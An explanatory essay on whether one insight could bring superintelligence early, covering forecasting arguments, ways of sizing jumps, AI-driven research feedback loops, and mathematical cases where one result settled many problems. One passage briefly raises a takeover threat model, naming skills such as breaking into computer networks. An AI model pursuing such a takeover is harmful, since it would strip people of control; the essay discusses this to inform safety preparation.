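# Could a single insight bring superintelligence early? Sudden jumps in capability and the case for preparing

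## What is the claim, and what counts as a jump?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Such a system is still hypothetical, and most forecasts of when one might arrive chart how the abilities of AI systems have grown and extend the trend to some chosen level. These forecasts may miss a sudden jump, because today's AI may lack something that a single idea could supply. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* reported on a 2025 interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar. Bostrom thought one key insight in some laboratory might be enough, though a longer wait was more likely.

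People who want preparation to start now can accept both halves of that remark. Their argument holds even if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive early, as long as the chance is large enough, and the harm from being unprepared serious enough, to outweigh the downsides of preparing too soon.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows which ideas separate today's AI from superintelligence, or how many there are.
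2. The abilities that AI still lacks may share one hidden cause, and may look like separate problems only because nobody has noticed how they depend on each other.
3. If so, one insight could bring many of them at about the same time.
4. An early arrival is therefore likelier than forecasts built on separate steps suggest.
5. Being unprepared for an early arrival costs more than being prepared too soon.
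6. Preparation should therefore start from the early dates.

In this argument, an insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Suppose a forecaster counts five missing abilities and allows three years for each, one after another, for a total of fifteen years. If one insight supplies all five, the forecast should have been three years.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that AI's shortcomings share one cause when we don't know what is missing. There could equally be one missing idea or a long series of them. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says there may be one more layer of ability for AI to master, or ten. Ord also lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among fourteen common mistakes about AI dates. He points out that recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where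 a computer can check each answer and training can reinforce whatever worked. Other skills offer no such check, so AI's abilities have grown unevenly. This unevenness is some evidence against a single cause, but it reflects current methods, and a new insight might well provide a way around the missing check.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, examined a similar argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The argument is that if intelligence is conceptually simple, people might find it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step should be huge. The group was not persuaded, because inventors have found many simple things before, yet sudden jumps have been rare, so simplicity alone does not make a jump probable. It would change its mind if there were both strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even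 among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The assessment was made in about 2018, before large language models, so it is more relevant to the form of the argument than to present systems.

Someone can reject the shared cause and still accept the conclusion. Ord thinks AI is probably more than a decade from transforming the world, but he still wants governments to prepare for early dates as well as late ones. He compares them to a town under a volcano whose experts disagree about when it will erupt, some saying one year and some saying ten or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, and should begin on earthworks in case it comes late.

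### Some terms

The word "superintelligence" now has two meanings in the United States. In an executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order takes over the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. By that definition, superintelligence has existed for decades. The argument about early arrival uses the older and much more demanding sense of the word.

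Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as intelligent as humans, a lower bar than superintelligence. Many forecasts are about AGI or some other milestone, so they don't give a date for superintelligence.

A paradigm is a basic approach to building AI, such as today's approach of training large language models on vast amounts of text. An insight may improve the current paradigm or replace it.

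An overhang is a stock of unused computing power, data or knowledge that a new idea could exploit at once. *Discontinuous paths*, a short post, compares it to an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology kept in a locked room nearby. People could improve their lock-picking tools for years without getting in, until one more small improvement opened the door. In AI, the unused resource might be hardware. Finding a good design probably takes more computing power than training a system of that design, and training takes more than running it. Whoever finds the design may therefore already own enough computers to run a great many copies. AI Impacts answers that the copies would normally replace software only slightly worse than themselves, so an overhang can magnify a jump but cannot easily create one.

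A median estimate is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival, so arrival before it would not be unusual. Some of that probability can fall long before the median. For example, Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If a forecaster has already allowed for a sudden insight, the median includes that chance, and adding it again would count it twice. The fourth step of the argument therefore works only against forecasts that left the chance out.

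### Sizing a jump in years

A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above where its past trend would have put it. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. For example, if a measure has been rising by 10 units a year and then gains 120 units in one step, the step is worth 120 ÷ 10 = 12 years of earlier progress.

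There is a correction for elapsed time, which the group sets out in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. If a year passed between the last reading and the new one, the measure should have gained 10 units anyway, and the discontinuity comes to 11 years. In general:

size of jump = (gain ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last reading

In the group's own example, a measure had been growing by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The elapsed time is subtracted so that catching up after a delay doesn't count as a jump. A measure that stands still for a century and then makes all of the century's expected progress at once scores zero.

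When a measure grows exponentially, we calculate the size of a jump in doublings. If the measure has doubled every year and a new method multiplies it by eight, the jump is three doublings, or three years of growth at the previous rate.

The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve one draws through past progress. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were on a curve already bending steeply upward. The group therefore labels a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Only ten events in its search produced a jump that was both large and robust.

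Those thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale by the research institute Epoch AI that merges many AI tests into one score, has data only from March 2022, so a ten-year jump on it would be longer than the whole record. Arguments about jumps in AI are usually about months. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026, outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Subtracting the two months that passed leaves a jump of four months on Anthropic's index and none on Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's index includes more coding and more tasks in which the model acts on its own, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics.

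Neither scale measures ability itself. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* likens Epoch's index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the distance between scores. Converting points into years does not solve this problem, because on a scale that stretches at the top, the latest gain will look like more years of progress than it would on a scale that does not.

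A measure that starts from zero has no past rate to divide by. Superintelligence could pose this problem, since it could bring abilities that no machine has had before. AI Impacts argues that any important new ability should also show up on an older, broader measure that does have a past rate, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

### A step, a faster trend and a feedback loop

A one-time step, an acceleration and a feedback loop can each put AI ahead of schedule. On the earlier measure, which gains 10 units a year, a one-time step of 120 units puts AI 12 years ahead at once, after which it climbs at the old pace. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate, say to 20 units a year, and gives no lead at first. In a feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, so the rate keeps rising; in this example, each year's gain is a fifth larger than the last. The table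 shows the lead over the old trend for these invented numbers, in years of progress at the old rate.

| Time since the change began | One-time step of 120 units | Rate doubles | Each year's gain is a fifth larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 9 years | 12 | 9 | 11.8 |
| 12 years | 12 | 12 | 27.6 |

The feedback loop is invisible in its first year and far ahead by its twelfth. At this gentle pace, anyone watching the measure would have years to notice the loop, but they would have no warning before a step.

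One event can cause both a step and a faster trend. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

Something similar, though much smaller, seems to have happened in AI with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of ability. On three of them, two separate lines fit best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at writing working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. There had been reason to expect only the one-off jump, because more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models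 more time to think, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and developers cannot keep increasing that time at the same rate until manufacturers make many more chips. Epoch's steeper line is evidence that the gain was more than a one-off, but mainly in mathematics and programming, where the three accelerating measures are concentrated.

AI Impacts does not strictly count a feedback loop as a discontinuity, because each advance comes only a little faster than the one before, though a fast enough loop would look much like a jump from outside. Ord distinguishes two versions of the loop. In the older one, a single program repeatedly rewrites its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can step in. In the version now under way, thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, and AI takes over coding and simple experiments first.

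The best evidence on this second version comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for this speed-up, depending on how one analyses the tests, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

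A doubled pace is an acceleration, but it starts a runaway loop only if the better models raise the pace again. Informed people disagree about whether they will. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes that as a sign that time is short. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%.

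A loop does not need a single insight, because thousands of small improvements could drive it. If superintelligence came early that way, the people who urged early preparation would have been right about the date but possibly wrong about hidden connections. The two routes can also combine, since a modest idea that happened to make AI much better at AI research might start a loop or speed up one already running.

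### Know-how, test scores and effects on the world

It also matters whether the jump is in a laboratory's know-how, a system's measured ability, or the outside world. A laboratory can gain know-how months before any system displays it. The system's measured ability may then leap while the outside world changes slowly or hardly at all.

Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy that a given weight of explosive releases, yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per unit of cost. Penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. The group suggests an economic reason why value for money should change more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and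 buyers would pay far more for the better gun, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. The argument is theoretical, and the group offers little evidence for it beyond nuclear weapons. It also assumes that people foresee the gain and spend accordingly, which they would not do for an insight that nobody expected.

Ord expects a similar delay with superintelligence. He compares a newly trained system to the most brilliant graduate ever to enter the job market, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. Running Apple takes relationships, knowledge of the company's culture, and experience of events that happen once a decade. He puts the lag between extraordinary intelligence and senior-level competence at six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

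That lag would soften the economic shock of an early jump, but it is much less reassuring about safety. Ord sets the deadline for making AI systems safe at the point when they are doubling the pace of science and could take over the world if they wanted to. Some of the skills useful for a takeover, such as breaking into computer networks, don't require a long career inside a company.

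## Can one result settle many problems that seemed separate?

In mathematics and computer science, one result has often settled several problems that people had been working on separately, and sometimes there is a proof that settling one would settle the others. These cases show what such a connection looks like and how much solving one problem helps solve the others, but we can't learn from them whether AI's missing abilities are connected.

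### Reductions and NP-completeness

A reduction is a proof that we can turn any method for solving one problem into a method for solving another. Suppose a university must fit 100 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. For each exam, we write three statements: it is in slot 1, it is in slot 2, it is in slot 3. This gives 300 statements, each true or false. At least one of the three statements about each exam must be true, and if two exams share a student, they can't both be in the same slot. A workable timetable exists exactly when we can make each statement true or false without breaking any of these rules.

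The satisfiability problem is the general question of whether any choice of true and false obeys a list of rules like this. Any program that solves it can also schedule exams, even if its programmer never thought about exams.

In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that a huge class of problems reduces to satisfiability. The class, NP, contains every yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it might take to find one. A year later Richard Karp showed that satisfiability itself reduces to many familiar problems about routes, schedules, packing and networks, which brought the list to 21. Every problem in NP reduces to each of these "NP-complete" problems, so a fast method for any one of them would be a fast method for all. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its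 square or cube.)

More than half a century later nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Knowing that the problems were connected did not bring a solution closer and, if anything, made people more pessimistic, because failed attempts on thousands of different problems turned out to be failed attempts on the same one. Similarly, if AI's missing abilities all depend on one idea, then everyone stuck on any of them has failed to find that idea, which suggests that it is hard to find.

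A single proof can also settle many questions at once by showing that better methods probably don't exist. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard technique does is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem.

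### Fermat's Last Theorem

Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For most of the next 350 years, mathematicians worked on particular exponents or families of exponents. By 1993 they had used computers to prove the claim for every exponent up to four million, which left infinitely many exponents unproven.

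The eventual proof came from a different part of number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A modular form is a function with a high degree of symmetry. In the 1950s and 1960s mathematicians came to suspect that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is "modular", meaning that some modular form encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has in each system of clock arithmetic. This conjecture had no apparent bearing on Fermat's claim.

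In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey supposed that Fermat was wrong and that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p. He used that solution to write down an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), and argued that it was probably too peculiar to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what was missing from the argument, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. Any counterexample to Fermat would therefore produce an elliptic curve that was not modular, so if all such curves are modular, Fermat was right.

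Ribet's result meant that proving modularity would solve the problem, though many number theorists thought such a proof was out of reach. Andrew Wiles began working on modularity after hearing of the result, and in 1994, with Richard Taylor's help in repairing a gap, he completed a proof for a large class of curves that includes Frey's.

Someone trying to forecast a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1980 might well have charted the highest exponent for which the theorem was known to hold. That number kept rising, but it had nothing to do with when the proof arrived. A forecaster in 1987 could have known that a proof of the modularity conjecture would also settle Fermat's theorem, but would still have had to guess when modularity would be proved.

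### One algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of work produced only slight savings, many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3. They used this assumption to argue that other problems were probably hard too, for example because a faster method for one of them would also give a faster method for 3SUM.

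*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed that the assumption was wrong by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it.

Both results come from one algorithm because both problems reduce to finding every line that forms a side of a triangle in a network of points joined by lines. For the networks these reductions produce, this can be done by multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, called matrices, and reading off chosen entries of the enormous product. Calculating those entries one at a time is slow, and so is calculating the whole product. The new algorithm uses a multiplication method from 1982, built on an algebraic identity from 1981, but skips every step that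 contributes only to unwanted entries.

*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives a version with weaker exponents that makes the saving easier to see. Its algorithm calculates each wanted entry by adding six products from a shared pool and subtracting one product specific to that entry. The pool is small compared with the number of possible entries, so many wanted entries share products, and the algorithm computes each product only once.

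In some ways this result fits the argument that a single insight could bring superintelligence early. It looks modest, and its main ingredients had been in print for more than 40 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar shortcuts before, with different identities, and failed.

A fast method for 3SUM would help with dozens of other problems, but only if those problems can be reduced to 3SUM. A reduction in the other direction doesn't help. For example, replacing each number x in the list with the point (x, x³) turns 3SUM into the problem of finding three points on a straight line. Three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. The numbers −3, 1 and 2 add up to zero, and the points (−3, −27), (1, 1) and (2, 8) lie on a line of slope 7. A fast way to find three points on a line would therefore solve 3SUM quickly. But a general set of points doesn't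 come from a list of numbers like this, so the reduction doesn't turn a fast method for 3SUM into a fast way to find three points on a line.

The table shows what the new algorithm did for problems with different connections to 3SUM and shortest paths.

| Known connection | Examples | Effect of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions in both directions, so the problems are equivalent | Finding the second-shortest route; finding three evenly spaced numbers in a list | Faster methods |
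| The problem reduces to 3SUM or shortest paths, with no known reduction back | Finding the two points in a network that are farthest apart; packing a knapsack | Faster methods |
| 3SUM or shortest paths reduces to the problem, with no known reduction back | Finding three points on a line | No faster method, but the old evidence of hardness is gone |
| No known reduction to the triangle question | Satisfiability | None |

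A problem's place in this table depends on what people have proved. Tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the structures of RNA molecules, would have been in the third row a few years ago. In 2025 computer scientists proved the missing reduction, so when the faster algorithm for shortest paths was found, it made tree edit distance faster too.

The gain is tiny, and the algorithm so far has no practical use. For a network of n points, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 divides the number of steps by n^0.0005. With a million points, that is a factor of about 1.007, which reduces the number of steps by less than 1%. Even ignoring the new algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, the network would need about 10^602 points before the new method was twice as fast. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect that people can improve the exponents. Breaking the barrier at all may matter more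 than the size of the first improvement.

A related result later that month reached even further and had equally little practical effect. OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of true-or-false statements, even when each rule involves only three of them. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, found that many of those conclusions still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older, more cautious hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 statements and rules, which is more than any computer could store.

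The number of problems a result applies to therefore doesn't determine how much it helps with each one. Superintelligence would need an insight that applies to many problems and helps a lot with each.

### Local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture had broad and substantial consequences. A wave that starts spread around a sphere can focus near the centre and become far more intense there. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that the most extreme focusing must be brief, so the wave is much less intense on average over a period of time than at its peak. OpenAI announced the proof, which covers any number of dimensions, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* in October 2026.

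The proof also settled three other conjectures, because mathematicians had already shown that each follows from the one before. Xiangyu Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, sets out the chain:

1. Local smoothing implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which is about how well one can rebuild a function from its component frequencies.
2. Bochner–Riesz implies the restriction conjecture, which is about waves whose frequencies lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere.
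3. Restriction implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about shapes that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction.

Abram Besicovitch discovered about a century ago that a shape of this last kind can have zero area or volume. According to the Kakeya conjecture, it must still have full dimension, so it can't be small by this finer measure.

Sogge (2026), in *The Work of Hong Wang*, describes these conjectures as part of a "tower". Progress had been slow on the Kakeya conjecture, at the bottom of the tower. Roy Davies settled the two-dimensional case in 1971, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional case 54 years later, in 2025, with a proof of more than 300 pages. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected the four-dimensional case to be settled late in this century. Instead, the proof of the conjecture at the top of the tower settled every remaining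 dimension in 2026.

As with 3SUM, the connections work in one direction only. The proof of Kakeya in three dimensions did not prove local smoothing in three dimensions, and working up from Kakeya would have required a new proof at every level. OpenAI's proof follows a single quantity that includes the interference between different parts of the wave, whereas most earlier work analysed the wave at one scale after another and linked the scales by a chain of inequalities. Xiangyu Wang suggests that this difference may be why the proof succeeded, since each inequality can lose some information about how waves cancel each other out.

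Mathematicians were still improving partial results on the restriction conjecture when the proof appeared. In *Restriction estimates using multilinear Kakeya* (2026), Xiangyu Wang reports results that were the best known in several dimensions, including nine, until the proof superseded them. Anyone measuring progress by such results would have seen steady small gains and then a complete solution.

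### Known links and hidden links

A forecaster can allow for a connection that people already know about. The link between 3SUM and shortest paths was already taught at university. *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle* (2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that two triangle problems are hard if either assumption holds. *Exact-Weight Triangle*, an entry in an online list of open problems, noted in August 2026 that one sufficiently fast algorithm would refute both assumptions. An algorithm did so two months later. Experts were surprised that the assumptions failed, but had no reason to be surprised that they failed together. The links in the Kakeya tower were also public. They meant that one proof could settle all four conjectures, but they didn't indicate when it would come.

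The argument for preparing early depends on links between problems that nobody has noticed yet. Before Frey, the link between Fermat's theorem and modularity was one of these. A forecaster would have treated them as two unrelated problems and had no way of knowing better.

Some links between problems follow from published work, but nobody has combined the results to show them. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a small example. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis also disproves a separate hypothesis about satisfying as many rules as possible when they can't all be satisfied. The reduction that shows this was already available, but neither of the papers that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis mentioned the consequence.

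A method can carry over from one problem to another without any known reduction. In 3XOR, a variant of 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three of the given strings of zeros and ones cancel out. Nobody has shown that 3XOR reduces to 3SUM, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams found that the same approach speeds up both. Shared methods may be a better model for AI than reductions. A reduction needs exact definitions of both problems, and nobody has an exact definition of good judgement or of learning on the job. If abilities like these are linked, people will probably find out when a method developed for one also improves the other.

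We can't tell from these examples how common hidden links are. In each one, someone found a link, and there is no comparable list of problems that turned out to be unrelated. Long-standing problems in mathematics also attract people who look for connections, so forecasters should be wary of assuming that AI's missing abilities are linked just as often.

### Ten abilities and one idea

A hidden link between problems could bring superintelligence much sooner. Suppose superintelligence needs ten abilities that AI still lacks, and each has a 10% chance of arriving each year. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten after t years is (1 − 0.9ᵗ)¹⁰, which passes 50% in year 26. If one idea would produce all ten, and that idea has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which passes 50% in year 7.

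There are also cases in between, where the ten abilities depend on a few separate ideas, each with a 10% chance per year.

| Separate ideas needed | Year in which the chance of having all ten passes 50% | Chance of all ten within five years | Chance of no new ability in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 41% | 90% |
| 2 | 12 | 17% | 81% |
| 5 | 20 | 1.2% | 59% |
| 10 | 26 | 0.01% | 35% |

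Each ability has a 10% chance of arriving per year whether or not it is linked to others, so a forecaster who asked a different expert about each one would get the same ten answers in every row. The expected number of abilities to arrive in the first year is also one whether ten separate ideas each have a 10% chance or one shared idea has a 10% chance of delivering all ten. So even accurate forecasts for individual abilities can't show whether the abilities are linked.

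A lack of progress is also less reassuring than it might seem. If all ten abilities depend on one idea, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens in the first year, compared with 35% if the abilities are independent. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after a year without progress, put the chance of a single shared idea at about 72%. If one ability arrived alone, that would rule out a single idea behind all ten. AI's uneven progress so far does not rule this out, because the abilities still missing could be linked to each other.

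One unconnected ability is enough to undo much of the effect. If nine abilities depend on one idea and the tenth on another, superintelligence needs two ideas, and the median wait rises from 7 years to 12.

The example also assumes that the shared idea is no harder to find than any one ability, but it may be much harder. If the idea has only a 2.7% chance of arriving each year, the chance of having all ten abilities passes 50% in year 26, as it does when they are independent. Even so, the chance of having all ten within five years is about 13%, nearly a thousand times as high as with independent abilities. A hidden link can therefore make a very early arrival much more likely without changing the median.

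Two other assumptions are also unrealistic. The yearly chances never change, though more researchers and computing power would presumably raise them, and the shared idea supplies every ability at once, with no further engineering. The calculation also leaves out other reasons abilities can arrive close together, such as a large increase in computing power that helps with all of them. The number of abilities and the 10% chance are invented, and the calculation is not evidence that AI's missing abilities depend on one idea rather than ten.

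## Could one missing idea stand between today's AI and superintelligence?

Nobody can prove that the abilities AI lacks depend on one another, because we don't have exact definitions of them. Supporters of the idea that a single insight is missing argue instead from how sudden progress happens in other fields, and from the human brain, which has the general ability they think AI lacks.

### Cascades, cycles and insights

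One way steady work can produce sudden results is through a "cascade", in which one advance leads to a different one, which leads to another (Yudkowsky, 2008, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*). Farming kept people in one place and made trade regular, regular trade led to records of debts, and the records led to writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, suspects that human intelligence evolved in a similar way, with each improvement happening to bring the next one within reach, so that evolution did not have to speed up.

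In a cycle, the output of a step becomes the input for the same step. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On December 2, with 57 layers in place, the team drew out the last control rod a little at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each pull, but after the final twelve inches it kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes.

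In that reaction, k was 1.0006, which turns a thousand neutrons into about 400,000 after 10,000 rounds of splitting. If k had been 0.9994, just over a tenth of one per cent lower, only two or three neutrons would have been left. The reaction behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses a cycle of this kind, in which AI helps to build better AI. The equivalent of k would be the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. If that number is just below 1, a modest idea could raise it above 1, and the idea's importance would come more from its timing than from its quality.

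But as a reader of Yudkowsky's post objected, Fermi had a precise theory that predicted the threshold, and nobody has one for AI. Yudkowsky also accepts that the comparison is inexact, because every neutron does the same thing, whereas a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

Insights can also bring sudden progress, and Yudkowsky's example is calculus. To illustrate life without insights, he imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover almost every sum the creatures meet, so there is no selection pressure for general addition. People who think AI lacks one big idea believe it resembles these creatures, with a huge collection of special cases in place of something simpler. An insight can set off a cascade of other advances, but it can't be repeated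 for further gains, since nobody can redo what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful.

### A last key insight

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* approaches sudden progress through a formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets out:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If 100 units of effort go into a system with a recalcitrance of 50, it gains 2 points a year. An idea that cuts the recalcitrance to 5 raises that to 20 points a year without adding people or money.

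Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. Whether that can happen depends on how the parts of a system combine. Suppose a system has five components, four of them 90% as good as they could be and the fifth only 1%. If overall ability is the average of the five, it is 72%, and raising the fifth component to 90% adds 18 points. If the components multiply, so that one bad component ruins the whole, overall ability is about 0.7%, and the same improvement raises it to 59%. In that case, years of work on the other four components would barely have raised the whole system's test score before the fifth improved.

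Today's AI writes software and proves theorems, so it clearly isn't a system at 0.7%. If it lacks a key component, its developers must have found workarounds. The missing idea would cause a jump only if it worked much better than they do.

Bostrom also describes how progress can speed up when one method overtakes another. Suppose the best method scores 60 and gains 1 point a year, while an obscure one scores 20 and gains 10 points a year. Anyone who measures only the leading method will see slow progress for more than four years, then progress ten times as fast once the obscure method takes the lead. This is an acceleration rather than a jump, and people could predict it by measuring both methods.

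The guide's writer does not find Bostrom's case persuasive. A last key insight is conceivable but seems rare in large projects, and one could make the same argument about any project, even one unrelated to intelligence. The formula can't settle the question because it is true by definition. Using it to predict anything would require a unit of intelligence and a way to measure recalcitrance in advance, and Bostrom provides neither.

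An overhang would help a new idea produce new abilities quickly. Normally the inventors of a new design must raise money, build data centres and gather data before they find out what it can do. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, points out that developers spent most of those years scaling up. They have now done so, and any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. The company would have to take computers away from other work, but that is much faster than building new ones.

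Bostrom also expected an overhang of written knowledge, because a human-level AI could read the whole internet and become much more capable. The guide asks why a system able to read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This objection has held up well, since developers trained language models on vast amounts of text long before the models were as capable as people. A new paradigm would therefore benefit from this overhang only if it could learn much more from the same text. More generally, developers tend to use cheap resources as soon as they can, so if a large stock is still unused when the insight comes, there must be a reason earlier systems couldn't use it.

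### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models don't have it.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. People have had much the same brain since they lived on the African savannah, and with it they have invented farming, science, computers and rockets. Evolution can't have prepared them for these tasks one by one. Byrnes credits the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and learns everything by a single method. The genome that specifies the whole brain is fairly small, so the method can't be enormously complicated. There are dozens of theories about how it works, but nobody has turned any of them into a useful program.

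If Byrnes is right, the abilities AI lacks all come from the same way of learning. A person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar robot by practising for a few hours, with no change to the brain's design. Byrnes expects that a future AI could likewise work out robotics, industrial design or how to run a company for itself, without a separate research project for each.

The brain is strong evidence that such learning is possible, but weaker evidence that it depends on one idea. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations, each of which might be hard to discover. AI Impacts raises another doubt. Humans may owe their success over other apes less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing discoveries.

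Byrnes guesses that under the new paradigm, one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level and run it at human speed. He puts the computing needed for training at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. If so, the budget for one of those models would pay for a thousand attempts.

Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions. If the work divides evenly, a team of 100 could do 30 person-years of it in under four months. The estimate excludes the work needed to reach those first results, which Byrnes expects to be most of the total.

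He gives several reasons for expecting the last stretch to be short:

- Language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, which takes them quickly to about the level of that writing and gives them no clear way past it. A system that works things out for itself has a slow start, but whatever gets it to human level should also take it further. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself.
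- Once a human-level system exists, its developers can make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn.
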